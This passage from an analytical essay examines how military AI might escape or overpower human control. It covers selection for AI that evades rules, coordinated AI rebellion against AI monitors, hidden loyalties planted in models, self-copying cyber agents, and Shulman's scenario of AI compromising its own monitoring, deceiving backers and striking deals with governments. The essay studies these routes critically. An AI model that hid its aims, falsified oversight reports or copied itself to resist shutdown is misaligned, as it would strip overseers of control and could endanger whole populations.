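An AI might also come to seek power without working out that power is useful. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition among companies and armed forces will act on AI much as natural selection acts on animals. Selection requires that individuals vary, that later generations resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions, since developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

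Hendrycks compares an AI that never breaks the law with one that tries not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will tend to perform better, and more companies will adopt it. People are also more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to remove than one their daily operations depend on. He calls the traits that spread this way selfish, meaning only that they help a system spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* applies the word even to an AI that helps people develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand.

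The speed of selection depends partly on how often an army replaces its software. Suppose 1 per cent of its systems have weaker constraints than the rest and spread 10 per cent faster in each generation. They will make up half of the total after about 48 generations, which takes about four years if the army replaces its software every month and almost half a century if it does so every year. If inspectors notice the weaker constraints and remove enough of these systems to cancel their advantage, their share does not grow.

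The outcome therefore depends on which traits the people choosing the systems can detect. Commanders want weapons that obey, so they would quickly reject one that openly ignored orders. They would have more trouble spotting a system that only appeared useful, and Hendrycks expects selection to favour such systems. Some dangerous traits may also be useful in battle. For example, a drone that ignores doubtful radio signals is more likely to survive enemy interference but harder to recall.

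Hendrycks considers whether selection might instead favour AIs that are kind to humans, since cooperation has evolved in many animals. Animals and people often help those who can return the favour, but he expects humans would eventually have little to offer much more capable AIs. AIs might also discover moral truths by reasoning, but relying on that would require confidence that such truths exist, that acting on them would be good for humans, and that AIs would choose to act on them. He thinks careful training, internal constraints and institutions could together counteract selection, although each has weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues add that states will want AI that serves their own interests, and that systems which do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do.

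### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that fears about power-seeking AI often conflate three claims: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most intelligent agents will therefore seek it, and that they will seek so much of it that humans permanently lose control of their future. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail.

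Gallow tests the idea with decision theory by asking what choices an ideally rational AI with randomly chosen desires would probably make. He finds that it would tend to keep its desires unchanged, leave less to chance and choose actions that give it more options later. He finds no general tendency for it to preserve itself, improve its own thinking or gather resources. He concludes that these results give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

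Other researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is common. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and stay in whichever of two positions it prefers. If these three end states are ranked by value in every possible order, being off comes first in only a third of the rankings, so "most" sets of values favour staying on. The full theorem extends this reasoning to far more complicated sets of choices.

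Thorstad replaces the off state with a large set of harmless states that the robot can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. The same counting argument then implies that most robots would go to those states and stay there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make a robot harmless. If a sensible robot would treat all those states as much the same as being off, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

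He also denies that a trained AI could just as easily have had any of the reshuffled values. Training, like upbringing, makes some values much more likely than others. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and although swapping those two values would make him a robber, this does not show that he nearly became one.

These objections undermine the claim that almost any capable AI would seek dominance. They are weaker against Turchin and Denkenberger's argument about a cooperating AI, because its owners would want it to seek power, so we wouldn't have to infer that it would from a random choice of goals. They are also compatible with Hendrycks's argument, since competition is one force that could make some values more likely than others. Even so, an AI built to defeat a rival army might care enough about human life never to turn on its owners.

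Thorstad thinks language models are already much better at recognising such limits than the AI in older thought experiments. He asked GPT-4o whether it would consider giving every living person tumours for use in medical trials, in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But what a model says about an imaginary plan does not always match how it acts when it has a task to finish.

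### Rule-breaking in 2026

Rendall and colleagues say that, to obtain a reward, AI systems have already knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them. They cite 2026 reports on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on a security incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute.

The most advanced models can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently then. Good answers to hypothetical questions, like those GPT-4o gave Thorstad, are therefore weak evidence that a model will follow the rules when it is actually used.

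The incidents support Omohundro's prediction that a capable system may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around. They are much weaker evidence that AI will seek dominance, because they involved breaking a rule to obtain a reward. To seek dominance, a model would need to have a goal that outlasted its task, build up power for later use, and plan against the people who could stop it.

Researchers disagree about how likely such behaviour is. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An armed force could make power-seeking more likely by giving an AI model weapons and a standing order to prevent a rival from ever gaining an advantage.

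## Replacing soldiers and commanders until humans no longer hold force

Military AI could also come to act against human wishes without a flash war or a power-seeking system. Armed forces could replace soldiers and officers with machines until the people of a country, and perhaps even its rulers, no longer held any force themselves, even if no one had lost a battle.

### Why rulers have needed willing soldiers

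Rulers need other people to collect taxes, guard prisons and carry rifles. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-assisted seizures of power at the Oxford research group Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that even a dictator depends on many such people and has to care what they think, because they might replace him. He added that industrial countries gained an advantage from having an educated, free population, which helped democracy emerge. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that weapons became so expensive that only states with broad popular support could afford enough of them to compete with other great powers.

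Soldiers can also limit a ruler by refusing orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he lift it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers responded. Colonel Kim Moon-sang three times refused the troops' helicopters permission to enter Seoul's airspace, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building but told his troops to stop before a bridge and wait. The legal director of one army corps reported that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) adds that a brigade commander at the scene kept the live ammunition himself.

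The helicopters arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes late, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law at 01:02. The troops had 82 minutes to stop the vote, when they could have had about two hours, and none of them fired at a citizen.

The officers had help in saving the Assembly. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, also credits the citizens who rushed to the building, the lawmakers who climbed its walls and the agreement between parties. Some commanders did obey orders. In September 2026 a court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for sending troops and organising teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). But the vote could have failed without the soldiers' reluctance. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* reports that in 1952 a South Korean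 president ignored a similar resolution.

### The same night with machines

Suppose Yoon had commanded an automated force. Software controlling the airspace checks that the helicopters' request carries a valid code and approves it within a second. The helicopters land at about 23:00. Cho's troops are robots, and they cross the bridge. The real field commanders had room to hesitate because they had received only broad instructions, such as "occupy the National Assembly". A capable planning system works out the routes and timing itself. The robots arrive already loaded, so no one can withhold their ammunition. The army's lawyers may still object, but the order no longer has to go through anyone who listens to them.

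An order is more likely to be stopped if it must pass through many people who judge it differently. Suppose it must pass through 20 officers, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the order gets through about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). With only three officers, it gets through 73 per cent of the time. If 20 identical copies of an AI model replace the officers, with the same 10 per cent chance of refusing but all responding in the same way, it gets through 90 per cent of the time.

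Human officers are less of a safeguard than the 12 per cent figure suggests, because they watch what their colleagues do and a refusal often only delays an order. Won acknowledges that people lower in the chain of command have carried out many of history's worst atrocities. A machine that reliably refused orders to commit atrocities could do better. But 20 people with different upbringings, friends and consciences give an unlawful order more chances to fail than 20 copies of a program.

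### Gradual disempowerment

This could happen even if no president planned it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the state, the economy and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps. Some of that influence is explicit, such as voting. The rest comes from the state's need for people to work, pay taxes and serve in its forces, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. That reason weakens as AI takes over the work. Votes also become harder to defend, because a government that ignores them has less to fear from strikes, protests or its own police.

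People might still live well under such a government while having less and less say in it, which is relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute when they can no longer secure even their basic needs.

The danger comes from a large force that does not need people, not from a small army in itself. Costa Rica has had no army since the 1940s and is still a democracy. Governments that live off oil or minerals often become less accountable than governments that depend on taxing their citizens, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, uses this precedent in its argument. Revenue from AI companies might have the same effect. The precedent supports the claim that dependence on citizens restrains governments, but it is only partial, because oil states still need human soldiers and so cannot show what would happen without them.

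Fujimoto and Benz apply the idea of gradual disempowerment to armed forces. A commander who compares a human crew with a faster, cheaper machine may think it irresponsible to keep the crew. As machines do more of the work, operations become harder for people to follow. The remaining officers can then supervise less, which makes them look less useful too. In the extreme case, a state might put its military AI ahead of human welfare, for example by giving scarce electricity to a military data centre rather than a city.

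Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. A country that distrusts enemy officers may still prefer them to machines that pursue military objectives without compassion. Generals should readily support this demand, since human control may also slow the enemy, but they would be less willing to accept the same limit on their own forces.

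An army might not notice that it was losing human control. Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Losing the Loop* that as military AI becomes more autonomous, it affects how people take part in decisions. The army would learn little about this by counting the officers who sign orders. Suppose those officers used to overrule one AI recommendation in 50 and now overrule one in 5,000. The software may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking it. To find out, the army could add known errors to the recommendations and see how many the officers caught. Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to develop ways to detect such changes over time, before people have given up their authority.

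### Machines that guard other machines

In the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano (2023) imagined this replacement spreading through the whole economy before anything went wrong. In his scenario, AI systems run factories and data centres, write most computer code and would fight any war. People working in these areas rely on AI to tell them what is happening. Because few humans understand the details, AI systems also do most of the work of catching AI systems that misbehave.

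Christiano does not think this arrangement is necessarily bad, and his optimistic scenarios include it too. If one system misbehaves, others can oppose it or alert people. Safety then depends on the systems, including those acting as guards, not all turning against humans at once.

He compares the situation to a human revolt or coup. As long as a system expects the others to obey, rebelling is a losing strategy, because they would stop it. If it expects enough of them to rebel, joining them may be the better strategy. Systems could therefore obey for years and then rebel together. A war could trigger this by making it harder for people to notice problems and intervene. Each system that misbehaved would make human control look weaker to the rest, so more might join.

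The simplest reason systems might fail together is that they are copies of the same model and share its faults. Different models may also have similar faults because they learned from similar data by similar methods. Systems may also share incentives. For example, an army might train one program to choose targets, another to assess the damage and a third to audit the reports, and reward all three when a campaign appears to succeed. Each could then score better by letting an exaggerated claim pass, even if they never communicated, so all three would be biased toward overstating success.

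Correcting small failures could make the problem worse. If trainers punish every failure they notice, the systems may learn to behave well, or they may learn to misbehave only when nobody can catch or correct them. Christiano says it is unclear which they would learn.

He put the likelihood of outcomes like this in the "tens of percent" and expected laboratory experiments would probably give clear warning if the problem was real. He also thought people would probably have coped if every system trained with deep learning had turned on them at once in 2023. That judgement depended on how little those systems controlled, so it becomes less reassuring as armies and companies give AI more control.

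The argument is stronger for shared errors than for a shared rebellion. A thousand drones with the same fault may all misread a signal without working together. A program that falsifies its own scores gains nothing from helping another program seize a missile base. Christiano accepts that if systems only wanted brief control of their own computers, the result would be strange local failures, which could serve as warnings. A takeover would require many systems to have goals that each could advance by removing humans from power, and to recognise the right moment to act.

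### An army that always obeys

AI systems that never rebelled could still help a few people take power from everyone else. Forethought describes three ways this might happen, all of which require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025.

In the first case, an army openly builds machines loyal to one leader. During a crisis, it might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The leader would already have the authority to demand this, and could present it as ordinary civilian command of the armed forces.

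AI could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. The head of an AI company might tell the systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and eventually to the ones that design or control weapons. An army inspecting the weapons would then have to find a loyalty that highly capable systems had worked to conceal. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the AI of the time was not clever enough to do this well, and that extensive testing would probably reveal it. But he considers a secret loyalty more technically plausible than a hidden goal that arises by accident, because someone would be working to create it.

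The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A president with sole control of the best hacking system might disable part of an automated army and use the rest to impose martial law. A chief executive might have AI design and manufacture a private drone force, with no human workers to report it. Neither plan would require the army's own machines to be disloyal.

Coup plotters would not need to automate the whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Coups have been rare in mature democracies. Forethought's explanation is that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines might lack this loyalty unless someone built it in.

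Perfectly obedient machines would therefore not defy their commander and seize power, but they would make it easier for him to stage a coup. He might even become more secure afterwards, because AI could replace the allies who helped with the coup and might otherwise demand a share of power or remove him. If the machines had only pretended to be loyal, as Forethought warns, the coup might succeed briefly before they took power themselves.

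In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei imagines an extreme version of an obedient army, with millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by powerful AI and all coordinated by an even more powerful system. He thinks such a swarm might defeat any army in the world and suppress dissent by following every citizen. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how cruel those people will be. Amodei's main fear about these weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

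Amodei does not want democracies to give up such weapons. He says drones have been essential to Ukraine's defence and would probably be essential to Taiwan's. But he worries that democratic governments might turn a drone army on their own people, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee it. Amodei has a commercial interest in supplying AI to democratic armed forces, although he also lists AI companies among the possible threats. The idea of an unbeatable swarm of a billion drones rests on conjecture about future manufacturing as well as future AI, but a ruler who wanted only to hold the capital could manage with far fewer drones.

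### Requiring many approvals

Forethought suggests several defences, starting with a rule that nobody may control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. One option is to require several senior officials to approve any large operation, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Another is to have many lower-ranking officers each command a small group of machines, so that a general would need their cooperation, as he does now.

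The Seoul case favours the second design. The five commanders the court sentenced had all gone along with Yoon's plan, so a rule requiring their approval would not have stopped him. Most of the known refusals came from colonels and lieutenant colonels. A president can choose a handful of loyal generals much more easily than several hundred loyal officers.

Spreading command among so many people brings back some of the delay that armies hoped to avoid by using machines. That delay matters little when the order is to send robots to a parliament, so an army could keep its fast missile defences and still require many approvals before machines moved into a city. But the officers giving those approvals could be misled about what was happening. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them that the coup already has broad support. Officers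 could still refuse, but each would expect to be alone in doing so.

### Buying from several suppliers

If the machines come from different companies, a hidden loyalty or fault in one company's products need not affect the others. Suppose an army has four suppliers, each with a 10 per cent chance of delivering compromised systems, and a coup needs all four to be compromised. If the risks are independent, the chance of that is one in 10,000. Adding a 5 per cent chance of a common cause that compromises all four raises the total to about one in 20.

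In Forethought's example of a common cause, four weapons makers all use AI from the same laboratory to design their products, so an army would also have to make sure that they used different AI developers. Even then, the shared incentives in Christiano's scenario would remain, and variety would do little against a head of state who openly required every supplier to make its machines obey him. Variety is still worth having, mainly as protection against a secret plot inside one company.

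### Training AI to refuse unlawful orders

The remaining defence is to make machines that refuse orders as soldiers can. Forethought recommends training military AI to obey the law and to refuse orders to break it, and then having independent groups search for situations in which it fails to do so.

In a coup, however, people usually disagree about what the law is. South Korea's constitution gives the president the power to declare martial law, and Yoon argued that he had used it to end a paralysis of government. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the trial court rejected this argument and convicted him of insurrection on 19 February 2026. That ruling came more than 14 months after the event, while a robot at the Assembly's door would have had to decide within minutes whether he was acting lawfully.

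Leaders can also create the facts that make an order look lawful. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, cut from 30, for ordering secret drone flights over Pyongyang to justify his declaration. If North Korea had retaliated, the emergency would have been real, and a machine trained to respect lawful emergency orders might have obeyed his orders.

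Colonel Kim stopped the helicopters by asking what they were for and refusing when he got no clear answer, without having to settle the constitutional question. A machine could follow a similar rule, though plotters with a capable AI adviser would have a convincing answer ready. Forethought also considers a simpler rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on their own country's citizens, so human soldiers would have to deal with any human uprising. Testers could check compliance with this rule more easily than with a general duty to obey the law, but some cases would still be difficult, such as a citizen fighting for an invader.

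Armed forces may not want machines that can refuse orders. According to Forethought, today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If a machine could judge its own orders, an enemy might trick it into standing down. It might also disobey for bad reasons. In tests by Xu and colleagues, some models took catastrophic actions against a superior's orders. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether the most dangerous systems could ever allow disobedience like Petrov's and, if not, whether anyone should build them.

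A supplier could write refusals into its contracts, and a government cannot change a contract on its own. But it can look for a supplier with fewer conditions, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

Forethought therefore also recommends a remote off-switch that runs on fixed code rather than the AI's judgement. The switch would do little to stop a coup if only the president controlled it. A legislature or court could control a second switch, but anyone who stole the codes could disarm the country.

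## Gaining control of weapons, networks and people that already exist

The argument's fourth premise is that AI systems have or can get the physical means to prevail. An AI might not need to build these means, because states have already built drones, the networks that direct them and the organisations that supply them. This is a reply to critics who point out that software owns no factories. Anyone who stole the codes to an army's off-switch, for example, would gain power over its weapons without having built any of them. An AI could gain control of some of this existing force if a state gave it weapons, if it broke into networked systems, or if people agreed to act for it.

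### Weapons from a state

An AI needs the least skill to get weapons when a government puts it in charge of them, though it has to behave well until then. Carl Shulman, who researches advanced AI, described a possible outcome in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his scenario, AI systems have already broken into the computers used to train and monitor them. The monitoring reports still look good, so governments believe that AI is under control. Because they distrust one another, they let it build and run large automated forces. When a leader later gives an order, the forces ignore it, and no human army is left that could make them obey.

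Shulman thinks people could lose the contest long before that day, when they lose control of the software that checks the AI. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a programmer could build a secret login into it, which Patel mentioned as a human precedent for this kind of hidden access.

So far there is evidence only for the early part of this scenario. Armed forces are buying more autonomous systems, but people still fly most of the drones in Ukraine.

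The main obstacle is that weapons need crews. In the attack on the fuel trucks, people had to charge, arm and launch the brigade's hundred drones. If an AI openly turned on its commanders, it would have only the drones that were ready to fly when the crews stopped work. Those might be enough to seize a capital, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, but they would not be enough to hold a country for a year.

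However, crews stop only if they know something is wrong. A work order for 200 drones looks the same whoever wants them, so an AI could keep its crews working for as long as it hid its aims. But hiding its aims would limit how it could use the drones, because every strike would have to look like one the government might have ordered.

Refusing to fight, on the other hand, takes no fuel or ammunition. If a state had replaced its soldiers with machines, an AI that controlled them could disarm the state without attacking it. The state would then have to bargain with the AI or face its enemies undefended.

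### Software that copies itself

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that the debate about military AI has concentrated on the wrong weapons. Military ethicists write mostly about killer robots. Dubber and Lazar compare losing control of a tank or drone to an industrial accident, because the machine would soon run out of supplies. AI safety researchers worry about losing control, but they usually imagine a superintelligence and seldom explain how it would cause large-scale harm.

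Dubber and Lazar are more worried about military cyber agents, AI systems that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human direction. These would not have to be superintelligent. In 2025 there was no public evidence that any state had deployed one, but they see two reasons why states will want to. The first is that threatening another country's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful form of coercion. The second is that a cyber agent could serve as a "dead hand", which retaliates automatically if an enemy kills a country's leaders or cuts it off from the internet. This would appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. States would also have a reason to make a dead hand hard to recall, because it would not deter an enemy that could switch it off.

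An agent could make the problem worse by copying itself to other machines, either because its designers wanted it to or because it worked out that copies would help it finish its task. It could also spread one large model across computers in several countries, so that no single government could shut it down by seizing a building. If it stored each part of the model in more than one place, surviving copies could replace any that defenders removed.

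Suppose an agent has made 10,000 copies of itself, and defenders have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding and erasing each one. On average, ten copies survive, and the chance of erasing them all is about one in 22,000. A drone, by contrast, comes down when its battery runs out, even if no one finds it.

A few surviving copies of the agent matter only if they can multiply faster than defenders remove them. If every copy makes one new copy a week and defenders then erase 60 per cent of the total, the number falls by a fifth each week, and 10,000 copies shrink to one after about 41 weeks. If defenders erase only 40 per cent, the number grows by a fifth each week. Persistent defenders could therefore win without finding every copy at once, but the agent could do great damage in those 41 weeks.

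Dubber and Lazar concede that a model spread over distant computers would be slow and might be easier to notice, but they regard this as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. They cite WannaCry and NotPetya to show how much damage simple software can do. These two self-spreading programs caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although neither could adapt to what it found.

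But each of those programs was only a few hundred kilobytes, small enough to run on almost any office computer. The most capable AI models need many specialised chips, so far fewer machines could hold them. Dubber and Lazar reply that an agent could put full copies only on machines with enough computing power and leave tiny programs elsewhere. They add that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without anyone noticing in time. Even so, defenders would have fewer places to search for the model itself, and without it the tiny programs would be ordinary malware. Shulman thinks that because the giant data centres are few and easy to identify, an AI that had secretly taken over its own servers might do better to stay there and let people keep supplying it.

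Causing damage is also much easier than taking control. The $14 billion was less than 0.02 per cent of the world's economic output that year. An attack that left cities without power and water for weeks would be far worse, and could meet Dubber and Lazar's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. But an AI that blacked out a country would also cut off the data centres there. To rule the country, it would need a working grid and the engineers who repair it. Dubber and Lazar's argument therefore gives good reason to fear a lasting disaster that nobody can stop, but less reason to fear a takeover.

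Most of their remedies are familiar. They want operators to divide networks into segments, keep manual controls for water and power, and store essential records offline. They also want governments to stop passing such tools to proxies, because stolen or leaked software spreads more easily than uranium. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review from Lazar's own research group, adds that rules for training the largest models might not prevent the danger, since someone could build a cyber agent by combining less advanced tools that already exist.

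### Tests on simulated networks in 2026

In 2025, Dubber and Lazar thought that AI could already help with every stage of a cyberattack, but that no system could reliably plan and direct a whole operation. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models could do this on a simulated company network.

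The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it had no weak route deliberately left for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its test networks before. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had made news for being able to get through a small, weakly defended network.

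Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several test conditions that favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had planned. They had no passwords, but they started much like an intruder who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than the test required.

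The result matters for armed forces because they order spare parts, pay contractors and schedule transport on networks that probably resemble a company's more than a missile system's. An intruder in those networks could delay ammunition or learn where a unit was going. Defence contractors also do the kind of sensitive research that Zero Energy imitates, and flaws that an intruder plants in a weapon's design can end up in the finished weapon.

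The test is weaker evidence about whether models could gain control of weapons. Zero Energy contained no weapons, and the models did not have to stay hidden or keep their access while people tried to remove them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the older Astra model, suggests that these systems find hiding harder than breaking in. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Astra also failed against fully hardened targets.

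Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has to get past five alert defenders in turn, with a 52 per cent chance each time. About 4 per cent of attempts would succeed. At $168 an attempt, one success would cost around $4,400 on average, which is trivial for an army. But each failure would warn the defenders, who would not leave their defences unchanged for another 25 attempts.

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Such systems run equipment such as pumps and turbines, so breaking into one can have physical effects.

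All these tests measured what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. Models have also hacked real systems on their own. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) covers one such incident, involving OpenAI's agents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

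### Isolated weapons and defenders with AI

Armed forces keep many of their weapons off open networks, so an AI on the internet cannot reach those weapons directly. This isolation is a strong but incomplete defence, because isolated systems still need new software, maps and target lists, which someone has to bring in from outside. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010, reached equipment with no internet connection. But the attack took a great deal of skill and secret information about a single site, and an attacker would need to repeat that work for every type of weapon.

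Isolation also conflicts with the reasons for adopting military AI. A swarm has to communicate, and the Pentagon wants to connect sensors and commanders across all its services. Each connection gives an intruder another way in. Isolation offers no protection against an AI that the army itself has installed inside the isolated network. The objection that isolation prevents a takeover is therefore much stronger when an AI would have to break in than when a state has already armed it.

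Defenders have used AI too. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). If defenders can search their own code before an enemy does, the AI that makes attacks easier could eventually leave attackers with fewer flaws to find.

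For now, though, the centre thinks attackers have the advantage. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Software makers were then issuing record numbers of fixes, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were getting into organisations that had neglected basic precautions, and had exploited no new kinds of weakness. Fixing a flaw in a web browser takes one update, but a warship or a power station may run the same software for decades, and its operators may have to take it out of service to change that software.

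Defensive AI must also be loyal to the defenders. Shulman assumes it is not, because all the advanced systems want a takeover and can coordinate, as in Christiano's scenario. This is his largest assumption, since even a few loyal AI guards could oppose an AI attacker at its own speed.

### Hiring and persuading people

An AI without weapons could still pay people to do what it cannot. It would need money, a way to contact them and tasks that did not arouse suspicion. Shulman points out that North Korea steals money around the world, and that an AI with better hacking skills could do the same. It could then hire people electronically, including criminals, under false pretences.

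Patel objected that banks are full of delays and rules, and that someone has to turn up in person to open an account. Shulman partly agreed, saying nobody could build "a nation-scale military" by stealing tens of billions of dollars. He sees theft as a way to pay for quiet, limited actions that prepare for something else.

Many such workers would never learn who they were working for. An electrician who installs equipment for what looks like an ordinary company has no reason to ask who owns it. Discovery is a much better safeguard against large projects than against small ones. A data centre needs land, power and permits, and a private army needs thousands of people who talk to one another, so police, banks and neighbours all have chances to notice. When a project is discovered, some workers will quit, and those who stay will probably want more money.

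An AI could also win people over by persuasion, without paying them. Patel's example is Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades convincing southern conservatives that he was their ally and then, as president, did the opposite of what they had expected. A capable AI might deceive its backers in the same way, and might know more about them than Johnson knew about his. But Shulman does not regard persuasion as "a magic weapon", because people resist it strongly, and he expects it to be decisive only in combination with other methods. He offers no experiment to show how persuasive a machine could be. Johnson also had advantages that an AI would lack, including a career that his backers could watch and an office they could help him win.

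### An alliance with a government

Shulman's most ambitious suggestion is that an AI could ally itself with a country. Suppose the United States and its allies lead in AI, and one of their systems has escaped or controls its own servers. It contacts governments that are behind in the technology or on bad terms with the leading powers, such as North Korea, Russia or China. It offers technology that would help them catch up, in exchange for workers and sites where it can build data centres and robots under its own control. It could hand over something useful first to earn a government's trust, and warn that another government might accept the deal if this one refused.

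Patel hoped no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI could argue that it had never chosen the officials it was supposed to obey, that it had no wish to harm humanity, and that treating its partners well would require little of it. It could also make threats, including against the lives of individual leaders.

The AI would need only one partner. If 20 governments each independently had a 5 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept would be 64 per cent. But few countries have the chips, electricity and industry to be useful partners. If only three do, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Those three would also have the most to lose, and some might be building advanced AI of their own.

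A government that accepted would be in danger until its new technology made it stronger. Other states may hesitate to bomb a rival's research programme, but they would have a far better reason to attack a country sheltering a hostile AI. Shulman expects the AI to shorten this period by improving weapons the country already has. He recalls that in the opening phases of the two Iraq wars, American forces inflicted roughly 100 times the losses they suffered, largely because their weapons were better aimed. He also thinks AI could find hidden nuclear submarines by interpreting sensor data, though Fearon's points about decoys and random movements count against this. And unlike Iraq, the countries most likely to attack would have nuclear weapons.

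A government in such an alliance would know that it was serving an AI, so discovery alone would not end the arrangement. Shulman compares the AI to the Spanish conquistadors, whose local allies did most of the fighting against the Aztec empire. These allies knew they were fighting beside foreigners, but they resented the Aztecs and saw a chance to defeat them. The Spaniards later subjugated the allies too. The comparison shows that people may help a dangerous newcomer against an existing enemy, but it is less useful for estimating how often they would, because Shulman chose a case in which the newcomers won.

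Leaders could also agree to a deal that their people would not carry out. Engineers might refuse to connect the data centres, and officers might refuse to guard them, as some South Korean officers refused to help Yoon. The AI would depend on those people until it had machines that could do their work.

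## Robots, factories and energy as limits on AI power

An AI that relied on human engineers and guards would be vulnerable if they quit before it had robots to replace them. Critics who raise the physical-limits objection think robots that could run an industrial society are a long way off. They also doubt that anyone could build enough of these robots in secret.

### A population without hands

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the opposite case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than a person, because there could be so many copies of it. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. If training takes as much computing as running 300 million copies for a year, the company that trained the model already has the machines to run that many.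 Using another researcher's cost estimates and assuming that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, Karnofsky gets several hundred million copies, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

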